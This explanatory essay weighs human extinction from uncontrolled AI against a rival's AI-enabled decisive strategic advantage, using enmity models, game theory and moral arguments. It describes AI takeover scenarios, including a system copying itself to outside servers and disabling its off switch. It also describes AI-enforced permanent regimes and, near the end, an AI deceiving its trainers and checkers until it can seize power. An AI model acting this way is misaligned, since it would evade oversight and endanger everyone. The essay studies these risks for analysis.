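# Human extinction from AI compared with a rival's decisive strategic advantage

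## The two outcomes and why their ranking matters

People who disagree about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and about who should build it, tend to fear one of two outcomes more than the other. In one, an AI system that nobody controls kills humanity or permanently strips it of power. In the other, a rival state, company or small group has a system that works as intended and uses it to impose its will on everyone else. Guarding against the first outcome mostly means slowing down, through more testing, slower release or perhaps a halt, while guarding against the second mostly means building the system before the rival does. A government or company that cannot do both has to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other, which requires some view of which outcome is worse and by how much.

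The two fears start from much the same forecast. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the published statements of experts into camps. Adherents of a "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power. Adherents of an "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of such AI. Both camps foresee similarly fast and far-reaching progress, and they part over whether the operators can keep the system under control. (A "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work without bringing about either outcome. For anyone who believes that, the ranking hardly matters.)

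The two dangers differ in whether people control the AI, so evidence against one can be evidence for the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if takeover by an uncontrolled system turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse of an obedient one might become more likely.

### Terms

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Training objectives capture only part of what developers want, so training can have effects they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a small-scale example in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.

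*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at one game, a superintelligence would beat the best human teams at weapons research, persuasion and military planning. Many authors write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which need only match the most competent humans in every field.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize control from humans. The usual argument is that power and resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to acquire them. For example, if a company instructs a system to maximise profit, the system might copy itself to outside servers and disable its off switch, because it would earn nothing while switched off. Writers often call an AI takeover "loss of control", although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humans can lose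 control in other ways.

Takeover and extinction are separate events. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve "extinction" for the death of every living human, as an engineered pathogen might cause. They distinguish it from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all real influence over its future and every means of regaining it, though people may still live in comfort. Extinction is also harder to bring about. People are spread across the globe in very different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and simple survival would all fail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that if humans cannot regain control, the result need not be extinction but would last indefinitely.

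A *decisive strategic advantage* means advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Clear historical examples are hard to find. When an online reading group discussed the chapter under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants proposed two and settled on neither. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men, but disease and local allies were responsible for much of their success. The United States for a time had the only atomic bombs, but one participant doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a Soviet Union that had survived the German invasion. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, points out that domination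 may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate a rival today and still be unable to rule it.

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct an account in which AI might clear that higher bar in two steps. First, once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead compounds. The leader then uses that lead to build weapons and defences good enough to disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that the jump in capability would have to be very rapid, or others would keep pace, and would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough, because the leader might need to be many steps ahead and competitors can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

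*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any longer. An example would be a government whose automated surveillance finds every dissident early and whose automated army has no soldiers who might refuse an order. (*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.) Extinction is permanent, but a rival's rule might not be. A rival could use its advantage to secure its position by shutting down every other AI programme, but Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether a state that had won the race could stay stable at home.

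### Four outcomes, often run together

Talk of "losing the race" tends to blur who builds the system with whether anyone controls it. Four outcomes need separating:

- one's own side builds advanced AI and controls it;
- the rival builds it and controls it;
- somebody builds it and loses control, which is an *AI disaster* for all sides, with extinction as the extreme case;
- nobody builds it.

A rival's AI project could cause human extinction, so a rival who finishes first has not necessarily won anything. One's own project could also cause extinction, and it would make no difference to the victims which side was responsible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a hypothetical American national project would have to develop very intelligent systems and advanced weapons to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that either could lead to human extinction.

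Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to dominate foreign militaries would give the few people in charge of it the same superiority over their compatriots. A national victory could therefore lead to a *human takeover*, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control, and the winning country's own citizens might be among the losers.

Many formal treatments leave out the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state can end with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins, but without the risk of catastrophe.

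### A scale for the comparison

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of competition between AI developers, makes the ranking explicit by assigning a value to each outcome. A developer's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. Enmity here is the loss from a rival's victory as a fraction of the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured from the developer's own success. If extinction is a hundred times as bad as rule by the rival, e is 0.01.

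The number e is the highest risk of disaster that someone facing certain defeat by a rival would accept in exchange for winning if disaster is avoided. This assumes that they weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

- At e = 0 it does not matter who succeeds, so no risk is worth running to change the winner.
- At e = 0.5 the rival's victory lies halfway between one's own success and disaster. A coin toss between triumph and extinction is exactly as good as letting the rival win.
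- At e = 1 the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and any chance of winning, however small, is worth taking.
- Above 1 the disaster is preferable to the rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues allow that some teams might hate each other that much, but leave the case out of their model.

Roussel and colleagues use different units, in which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W, between 0 and 1, is the size of the winner's advantage, and C can be arbitrarily large. They insist on a large C because human extinction could be far worse than any strategic loss. On the older scale, the same judgement corresponds to a small e. Rescaling their numbers so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win stays at 1 gives e = W/(1 + C), though they do not make this conversion themselves. For example, if the race is winner-takes-all (W = 1) and a catastrophe is worth −4,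 e is 0.2.

### A worked example

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is on the brink of building superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance that building it would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States abstains. The argument would be the same with the countries swapped. China's project would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and Katzke and Futerman assume the United States considers these equally bad, so e = 1. They base this on a "realist" picture of international politics, in which a state cares above all about its own survival, so being at an adversary's mercy is already the worst case. Under these assumptions, the United States builds. They grant that from humanity's point of view, human survival matters more than American security.

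The following arithmetic uses their two percentages but is not theirs. Suppose first that the rival's project, if it goes ahead, is certain to stay under control, and that every result other than a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 1. Building then loses 0.10 on average and abstaining loses 0.20e, so building is better only if e exceeds 0.5. More generally, the break-even value of e is the risk of disaster from building divided by the chance that the rival wins if one abstains.

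If the rival's project also carries a 10% risk of disaster, abstaining becomes less attractive because it no longer rules out disaster, and the break-even point falls to about 0.44.

| Enmity (e) | Loss from building | Loss from abstaining, rival's project safe | Loss from abstaining, rival's project 10% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
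| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The rival's safety record matters a good deal when e is below 1, but not at e = 1, where both of the rival's possible results are equally bad. If the rival ran a 50% risk of disaster, building would be the better choice for anyone with the slightest preference about who wins. The claim that a careful developer should race to keep a careless one from arriving first rests on this calculation.

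The result depends just as heavily on the easily missed assumption that a world in which nobody builds advanced AI is as good as one's own success. Someone who expects the technology to cure diseases and multiply wealth will not accept that. If the world without it is worth 0.95 instead of 1, the break-even in the simpler case (a rival whose project is safe) drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and at 0.9 it drops to 0.1. Two people can agree on both probabilities and on how bad a rival's rule would be, and still disagree about whether to build because one is more impatient for the benefits.

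### When the rival reacts

The example also treats the rival's conduct as a fixed probability. But rivals watch each other, and if one side's decision to build makes the other more likely to build, the 20% depends partly on that decision. The problem then calls for game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for everyone.

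In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing brings victory if the other side holds back and avoids defeat if it races. The only equilibrium is for both to race, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view of the AI race to advocates of racing, and reject it.

A *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in that each side prefers to hold back if the other does. It therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Promises and inspections can therefore help a great deal, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a promise is worthless unless breaking it is punished. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

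Enmity helps determine which game the sides are playing, because it sets both what a side gains by racing alone and what it loses by being left behind. Yet writers on racing more often assume a value for it than defend one. Katzke and Futerman set it at 1 in their example. Armstrong and colleagues plot results for 0.5 and 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive advantage, but they don't pursue the point.

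Evidence about the size of e comes from moral arguments about what extinction would destroy and how long a rival's rule would last, and from comparisons between a misaligned AI and a human as ruler. Surveys record how people say they rank the two outcomes. The statements and actions of developers and governments are weaker evidence, because a company that races may believe a rival's victory would be dreadful or may simply think a disaster is unlikely. Evidence about how e affects behaviour comes from formal models and simulated races. The history of nuclear weapons is relevant to both the size of e and its effect on behaviour, since scientists and governments had to weigh the end of humanity against an enemy's victory and act on the answer.

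## Moral arguments about extinction and permanent rule by a rival

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from living later. Rule by a rival would probably leave most people alive, and later generations would grow up in whatever world the rival made. How much these outcomes differ morally depends on how much weight later generations deserve, how long the rule would last and what life under it would be like.

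### What extinction would destroy

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that human extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if the surviving 1% rebuild, almost all of human history may still lie ahead.

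Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported on researchers who asked 1,251 members of the British public versions of the question. In the basic version, where the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people, fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from that catastrophe to extinction was bigger than the step from no catastrophe to the smaller one.

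Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. The argument holds without the larger total of 10<sup>52</sup> lives or more, which assumes settling other planets and running minds on computers.

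On these assumptions, enmity towards a rival is tiny if the rival's rule is temporary. If a rival made life worthless for everyone on Earth for a century and humanity then recovered fully, the loss would be a hundred years out of a billion, so e would be one ten-millionth. A developer facing certain defeat by that rival should accept at most a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction in exchange for winning.

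These arguments depend on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the value of lives adds up, regardless of when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, tests this kind of reasoning with the example of a third child she could have had but did not. If that child's absence is no loss to the child, it is hard to see why the absence of ten million billion people should be a loss to them. Roberts also describes antinatalists, who go much further and hold that extinction would be obligatory even if all the future people would have been happy.

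By contrast, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) draw on Parfit's later work in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* to argue that possible people can have a claim to be brought into existence, though not one equivalent to the claims of people already alive. If they are right, future generations count for something, but the multiplication by 10<sup>16</sup> no longer follows automatically.

Other reasons to avoid extinction do not involve adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project that includes justice, science, the arts and people's hopes for their grandchildren. The philosopher Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are similarly "partial", because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may eventually favour letting the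 species end. If partial reasons are the ones that matter, the difference between extinction and conquest is smaller for the conquered, since a conqueror can also destroy the traditions and projects they care about.

The philosopher William MacAskill questions whether human extinction would leave the future empty. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If these replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears.

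That discount would multiply every value of e by four, because it cuts the loss from a disaster to a quarter. If a rival's rule would remove a tenth of the future's value, e would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. But the discount may not apply to an AI disaster. MacAskill thinks an AI that killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Whether that civilisation would have any value is a separate question.

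### Permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's argument also supplies the main reason for thinking the gap might be small. What makes extinction so bad, on his account, is the loss of the future, and humanity can lose its future without dying out. He defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and he divides such catastrophes into four classes:

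- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never attain something close to the best technology that is physically possible;
- flawed realisation, in which they attain it but get only a small part of the value it could have brought;
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

He calls the other three "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they would also blight almost all later generations. A rival's permanent regime would count as stagnation if it blocked new technology, and as flawed realisation if it developed the technology but used it badly.

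Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already listed a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among these dangers. He suggested that a small group might found one if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. He classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as "endurable", though he granted that it could mean the end for the groups it persecuted. The two regimes might be equally cruel, but he put them in different categories because the Reich would end and humanity could eventually recover.

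*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a similar scheme, which lists "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people. A reference page on the EA Forum describes his three types of dystopia, which differ in how many of the people living under them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. The page gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a fictional example of an enforced dystopia and North Korea as an arguable real one.

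These classifications give less support to a high e than they seem to. A regime counts as a flawed realisation or an unrecoverable dystopia only if almost all the value of the future is lost, so putting a rival's rule in either category assumes that e is close to 1. A permanent regime that preserved 40% of the future's value would not obviously qualify, although the loss would still be enormous. Bostrom and Ord establish that a rival's victory could be about as bad as extinction, but how bad a particular rival's victory would be depends on how long the regime lasts and what it does.

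### Whether a regime could last

The historical record is fairly encouraging. The economist Bryan Caplan examined it for a volume on global catastrophic risks, and in highlights he posted on Econlib (2005) he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In both the Soviet Union and China, the worst period ended when the leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

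Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, nevertheless took the danger seriously. A passage he quoted on Econlib (2008) gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. Developers in a race also need a different probability, the chance that a regime would last *given* that a rival had already won a decisive advantage, and that could be much higher. On the other hand, a thousand years is only a millionth of Parfit's billion, so a tyranny of Caplan's minimum length would still count for very little in Bostrom's calculation.

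According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, past regimes have succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual drift in values. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the outside forces almost by definition. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how AI might deal with the other two, and MacAskill recounts their argument in steps:

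1. The ruler writes a constitution, as complex as they like, and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. The ruler gives that AGI the means to do so. Police and military robots obey the constitution and watch for any attempt to build robots that do not.
3. The ruler stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later systems learn and change, the original AGI checks that they still hold to its goals.

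MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A country could set up such a system at home first and extend it abroad if it later became dominant.

The scheme works only if the ruler can give an AGI exactly the intended goal. This condition is demanding, but the comparison already includes it, because a rival who lost control of the system would have caused an AI disaster instead of winning.

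Two other technologies could prevent a tyranny from ending as earlier ones did. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler might also design the population, because most new minds after AGI would probably be artificial and their makers could choose what those minds want. MacAskill therefore thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would be more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it in secret. Such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

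Small risks add up over time, which is a good reason to doubt that anything lasts forever. Suppose a regime has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year. It then has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. To be likely to last a billion years, a regime would need an annual risk of almost zero. Bostrom makes a related point about technological stagnation. He thinks it is more likely to end the longer the period considered, although it might end in collapse or extinction instead of progress.

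MacAskill replies that a regime's risk of collapse need not stay constant. History could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Rulers die, children grow up with different values from their parents, inventions upset the balance of power and foreigners interfere, but each of these sources of change could end. Even new technology would stop causing upheavals once there was nothing left to invent. If so, most of the danger of collapse comes in the early years, and a regime that survives them might never fall.

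### Putting permanence into the comparison

A simple formula brings together the two things that matter most about a rival's rule. Let r be the chance that the regime eventually ends or reforms, leaving a future as good as one's own success would have brought. Let v be the value of the future if it never does, on the scale where one's own success is worth 1 and extinction 0. Then

value of rival rule = r + (1 − r)v

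and subtracting this from 1 gives e = (1 − r)(1 − v). The formula and the numbers that follow are illustrations and do not come from any of the writers discussed here.

With r = 0.3 and v = 0.2, rule by the rival is worth 0.44 and e is 0.56. If the permanent regime is bad enough that v = −0.5, the value drops to −0.05 and e rises to 1.05, so extinction is slightly preferable. The table gives e for other combinations of r and v.

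| Chance the regime ends or reforms (r) | v = 0.8 | v = 0.2 | v = 0 | v = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the regime will very probably end, how bad it is hardly affects the comparison with extinction. At r = 0.9, extinction is the better outcome only if v is below −9. If the regime is certain to be permanent, e equals 1 − v, so the comparison depends entirely on what life under the regime would be like.

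Small disagreements about permanence can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of a rival with a safe project, the break-even value of e was 0.5. Someone who believes that r = 0.3 and v = 0.2 should build. If they raise r to 0.4, e falls to 0.48, which is below break-even, and they should abstain. Nobody can estimate r, which depends on how long an AI-backed dictatorship would last, to within ten percentage points.

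The formula understates how bad a rival's rule could be in one respect, because it assumes that everything is good again once the regime ends. The regime could fall in a war that kills everyone, or its values could outlast it. MacAskill thinks that whether the United States or China became dominant could affect the long-run future even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

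It also treats r and v as independent, although the same policy might change both. A ruler who keeps people contented lowers r by removing the desire for change, and raises v, at least for anyone who thinks contentment is what matters. A cruel regime has a lower v but may provoke the resistance that ends it. The regimes most likely to be permanent may therefore be among the more comfortable ones.

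### How good one's own success would be

The scale gives one's own success a value of 1, which makes it easy to forget that this success might also be disappointing. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that people concerned with the long term pay too much attention to whether humanity survives and too little to how good the future is if it does. He calls these aims Surviving and Flourishing.

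MacAskill's main illustration assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment, and that if it avoids both, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the remaining 20% risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Leaving that risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these inputs are close to his own views. He also admits that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the distant future, and considers this the best argument against his position.

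His essay is about how to set priorities, but its reasoning also bears on how to rank extinction and rival rule. If one's own victory would bring a fraction a of the best feasible future and a rival's victory a fraction b, then e = 1 − b/a. If a is 10%, as in MacAskill's example, e is 0.2 for a rival who would achieve 8% and 0.8 for one who would achieve 2%. If a is 50%, e is 0.84 even for the rival who would achieve 8%.

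So a high e requires both confidence in one's own side and a low opinion of the rival. MacAskill believes that futures under human direction that are equally easy to imagine today probably differ greatly in value, so one winner's future could be much better than another's. But he also believes that a really good future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to aim for it, and he does not exempt any country or company.

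### Outcomes worse than extinction

When v is negative, permanent rule by a rival would be worse than nobody existing. Bostrom acknowledges this possibility in an endnote to his 2013 paper but does not explore it. He says that some states are much worse than death according to some theories of value, and that his scale of severity could be extended to include a "hellish" level. Other writers have developed a field of study around *suffering risks*, or s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). MacAskill says that preventing them might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about them.

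A rival's victory could lead to such an outcome if the person in charge enjoyed cruelty or was indifferent to it. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss people who combine traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, and point out that dictators with such traits were behind some of the worst catastrophes in history. With advanced AI, such a person might do far more damage and never lose power. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits, which could help screen people for very powerful positions.

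Even a low probability of a malevolent ruler can affect the ranking. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival's permanent regime would be half as good as one's own success, and a 10% chance that it would be five times as bad as that success is good. The average v is then −0.05, so the regime is slightly worse than extinction. People who think preventing misery matters more than creating happiness would give the bad case an even lower value.

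One reply is that a typical rival government wants a prosperous and admiring population and would gain nothing from torture on a vast scale. Another is that a ruler like Stalin could win an AI race but would not be a typical winner. A third is that such a person could also come to power on one's own side, so screening leaders at home might reduce the danger more than beating the rival would.

A misaligned AI might also cause enormous suffering, so a disaster should not automatically count as 0. If the average disaster is worth −0.2 and a rival's rule is worth −0.05, e is 0.875 (a loss of 1.05 divided by a loss of 1.2). Outcomes worse than extinction raise e above 1 only if they are more likely, or more severe, under the rival than under an uncontrolled AI.

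Extinction is also certain to be final, whereas people under a dictatorship might yet escape or their rulers might relent. Bostrom puts great value on keeping options open, because humanity may not yet know what a good future would be. Under a permanent dictatorship, though, only the rulers would still have options. MacAskill remarks that the people in power in such a world could change it if they changed their minds, but that they won't. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe could in principle be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Very few real decisions come with that certainty, and a mistaken choice of extinction could not be reversed.

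### Whose loss counts

The replies so far are based on the interests of everyone who might ever live. On that basis, the suffering of a single generation counts for little, and who wins matters mainly because of the permanent effects. The ranking of extinction and permanent rule by a rival looks different from the standpoint of people alive now.

For people alive today, extinction means losing the rest of their lives. The harm of the rival's rule as a fraction of that loss, e, depends on how much worse their lives would be under the rival. Suppose the rival's rule would halve the value of life for one billion people and make no difference to the other seven billion. Then e is 0.5 for each of the billion and averages about 0.06 across all eight billion. A government that cared only about the billion would accept eight times as much risk of extinction to stop the rival as one that cared about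 everybody. A dissident who expected torture might put e above 1, and a supporter of the rival might put it below 0.

Permanence matters much less if we care only about the present generation, since most people alive today will be dead in a century whoever wins. Bostrom notes an exception, which is that mature technology might let people live for an extremely long time, with how much life each person got depending on the resources they controlled. If so, even someone who cares only about the present generation should care whether the rival's rule would last and whether the rival would share resources.

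A state may differ from both groups. On the realist view that Katzke and Futerman adopt, its e is 1 regardless of r and v. The political scientist Nathan Sears objected to this kind of thinking in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2020). He argued that a danger to humankind is a danger to every state, so states that focus on protecting themselves from one another can fail by their own standard of survival.

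A determined realist could accept Sears's point and still keep e at 1, because the point shows only that extinction is *as* bad for the state as subjugation. The objection does undermine the idea that national security and human survival are separate goals, with governments responsible only for the first. It is also doubtful that a state's survival has much value apart from the people it protects. A state that loses its independence may leave millions of living citizens who can still raise children, practise a religion or work for liberation, whereas extinction leaves none. Even a government with no concern for foreigners or future generations would have reason to put e below 1 if it valued its citizens' lives as well as its own hold on power. During the Cold War, the philosopher McMahan (1986) called the question of whether Americans would be better "red or dead" too narrow, partly because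 it left out people in other countries and future generations.

### Which rival

Detailed comparisons of Chinese-led, American-led and company-led outcomes are scarce. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill asks whether a future under lasting American dominance would be better or worse than one under lasting Chinese dominance, and leaves the question open. He argues that anyone who thinks they can judge a civilisation run by AI to be worse than one run by humans has no good reason to say that the American and Chinese futures can't be compared.

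The comparison starts with the rival's values, which are hard to know in advance. Official ideology is a poor guide to what a leader would do with unlimited power and no opponents. Bostrom warned in 2002 that if a superintelligence arose suddenly, the resulting world might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers, and outsiders may know little about those values.

Checks on power are easier to observe, and a democracy starts with more of them than a one-party state or a company, but they may not survive victory in the race. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains that automation reduces the value of human labour, so a small group with a huge AI workforce could take over existing institutions or make them irrelevant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed a scenario in which this happens in the United States.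 Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The oligarchs come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. This resembles Ord's desired dystopia, and it could happen even if the United States won the race.

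The Chinese Communist Party ruled under Mao and also carried out Deng's reforms, so a one-party state can change course without a revolution, which is a reason to put r above zero. But Deng's chance came with Mao's death, and a leader who could live indefinitely or install a loyal AGI as successor might never give a reformer that chance.

A company would have no voters to answer to, and its directors answer to courts and shareholders only as long as a government can enforce the law against them. According to 80,000 Hours, a developer might escape that enforcement if it automated its own AI research and progress then accelerated rapidly, because it could gain a huge advantage in capabilities over everyone else. Even if the company did not want to rule anybody, a government could take it over or a few insiders could seize control of its systems, so knowing which organisation won may be little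 help in predicting who ends up in charge.

A rival's willingness to share may matter more than its ideology. Assuming that value rises in proportion to resources, a rival that took four fifths of the world's resources and used them for nothing of value, but left the rest for other people to use as they chose, would still leave v at about 0.2. If it left half, v would be at least 0.5. A rival can also promise to share before the race is over, and an AGI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes could make that promise binding. Both sides would need to verify that every police and military AI in either country was built to obey the treaty.

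## Comparing rule by a misaligned AI with rule by a human

Most of the calculations so far have given an AI disaster the value 0, which fits an AI that kills everyone and leaves nothing worthwhile behind. But people might survive an AI takeover, and the AI might do something valuable with the future. Let R be the value of a rival's rule and m the value of an average AI takeover, on a scale where one's own success is worth 1 and an empty future 0. Then e = (1 − R)/(1 − m). If m exceeds R, then e exceeds 1, and someone who cannot win should prefer an AI takeover to the rival's rule.

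*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues that a takeover by a person or small group using AI could be worse than a takeover by AI systems. Davidson describes the research note as rough and says he is "honestly leaning towards" thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

### The case for the AI

Davidson first compares an average AI with an average human. People fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas he found the AI models of early 2025 patient, honest, open-minded and kind. He thinks the difference comes from what each has been rewarded for. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and selfishness is often still rewarded within a single lifetime, because nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all the time.

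AI developers have more control. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. Developers can reward kindness far more consistently than any parent or society can, and can monitor the model's behaviour and some of its reasoning. Davidson accepts that they may sometimes reward the wrong thing, especially once models are clever enough to make bad work look good. He claims only that a well-behaved AI's values would probably be better than a typical person's, not that it would never seek power.

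Davidson adds two advantages of rule by an AI. A human ruler might be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be either. An AI able to take over would also be too intelligent to blunder into something like a war of threats that neither side wanted. Davidson calls this second advantage "a very big deal", but it seems weak. He grants that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well, and anyone who had conquered the world with a superintelligence would have such advice.

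Davidson himself doubts whether the first premise will stay true. He expects future models to spend most of their later training on tasks that software can score, such as programming and games. That would encourage drives to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid unnecessary work, none of which is a moral virtue. An AI with such drives might waste much of the future, though he thinks some training in kindness would still lead it to create a lot of value. He suggests training a programming model inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes having people grade how it treats them.

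### Whether good behaviour is evidence of good values

Davidson also posted his argument, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Many of the replies dispute that an AI's good behaviour shows it has good values. One commenter describes Anthropic's Claude as a fictional character that an underlying AI plays because its training and instructions call for it. The same AI can play unpleasant characters, and users can often talk it out of being nice. Another commenter answers that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. But no model has ever taken over the world, so good behaviour in other situations may not carry over to that one.

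Experiments with simple games give some support to the claim that models are nice. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for human players. But the results vary a lot between models. In another experiment, successive generations of AI agents decided whether to donate to one another. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet built cooperative communities, while those running on GPT-4o all stopped cooperating. These models are old, and they had nothing to gain or lose in the games, whereas a ruler has a great deal at stake.

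The most serious objection is that rewarding good behaviour in training may not select for good values. A very capable AI that wanted power would behave perfectly until it could take it, because its developers would change it or switch it off if it misbehaved earlier. An AI with good values would also behave perfectly, so both would earn the same rewards.

One reply is that developers can look for bad motives in an AI's reasoning as well as its actions, and can start with systems of roughly human ability, which are easier to check, before moving to more capable ones. This might work if each generation of trusted systems could reliably check the next. But if one generation deceived its checkers, it could not be trusted to check its successors.

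### Judging only those who seize power

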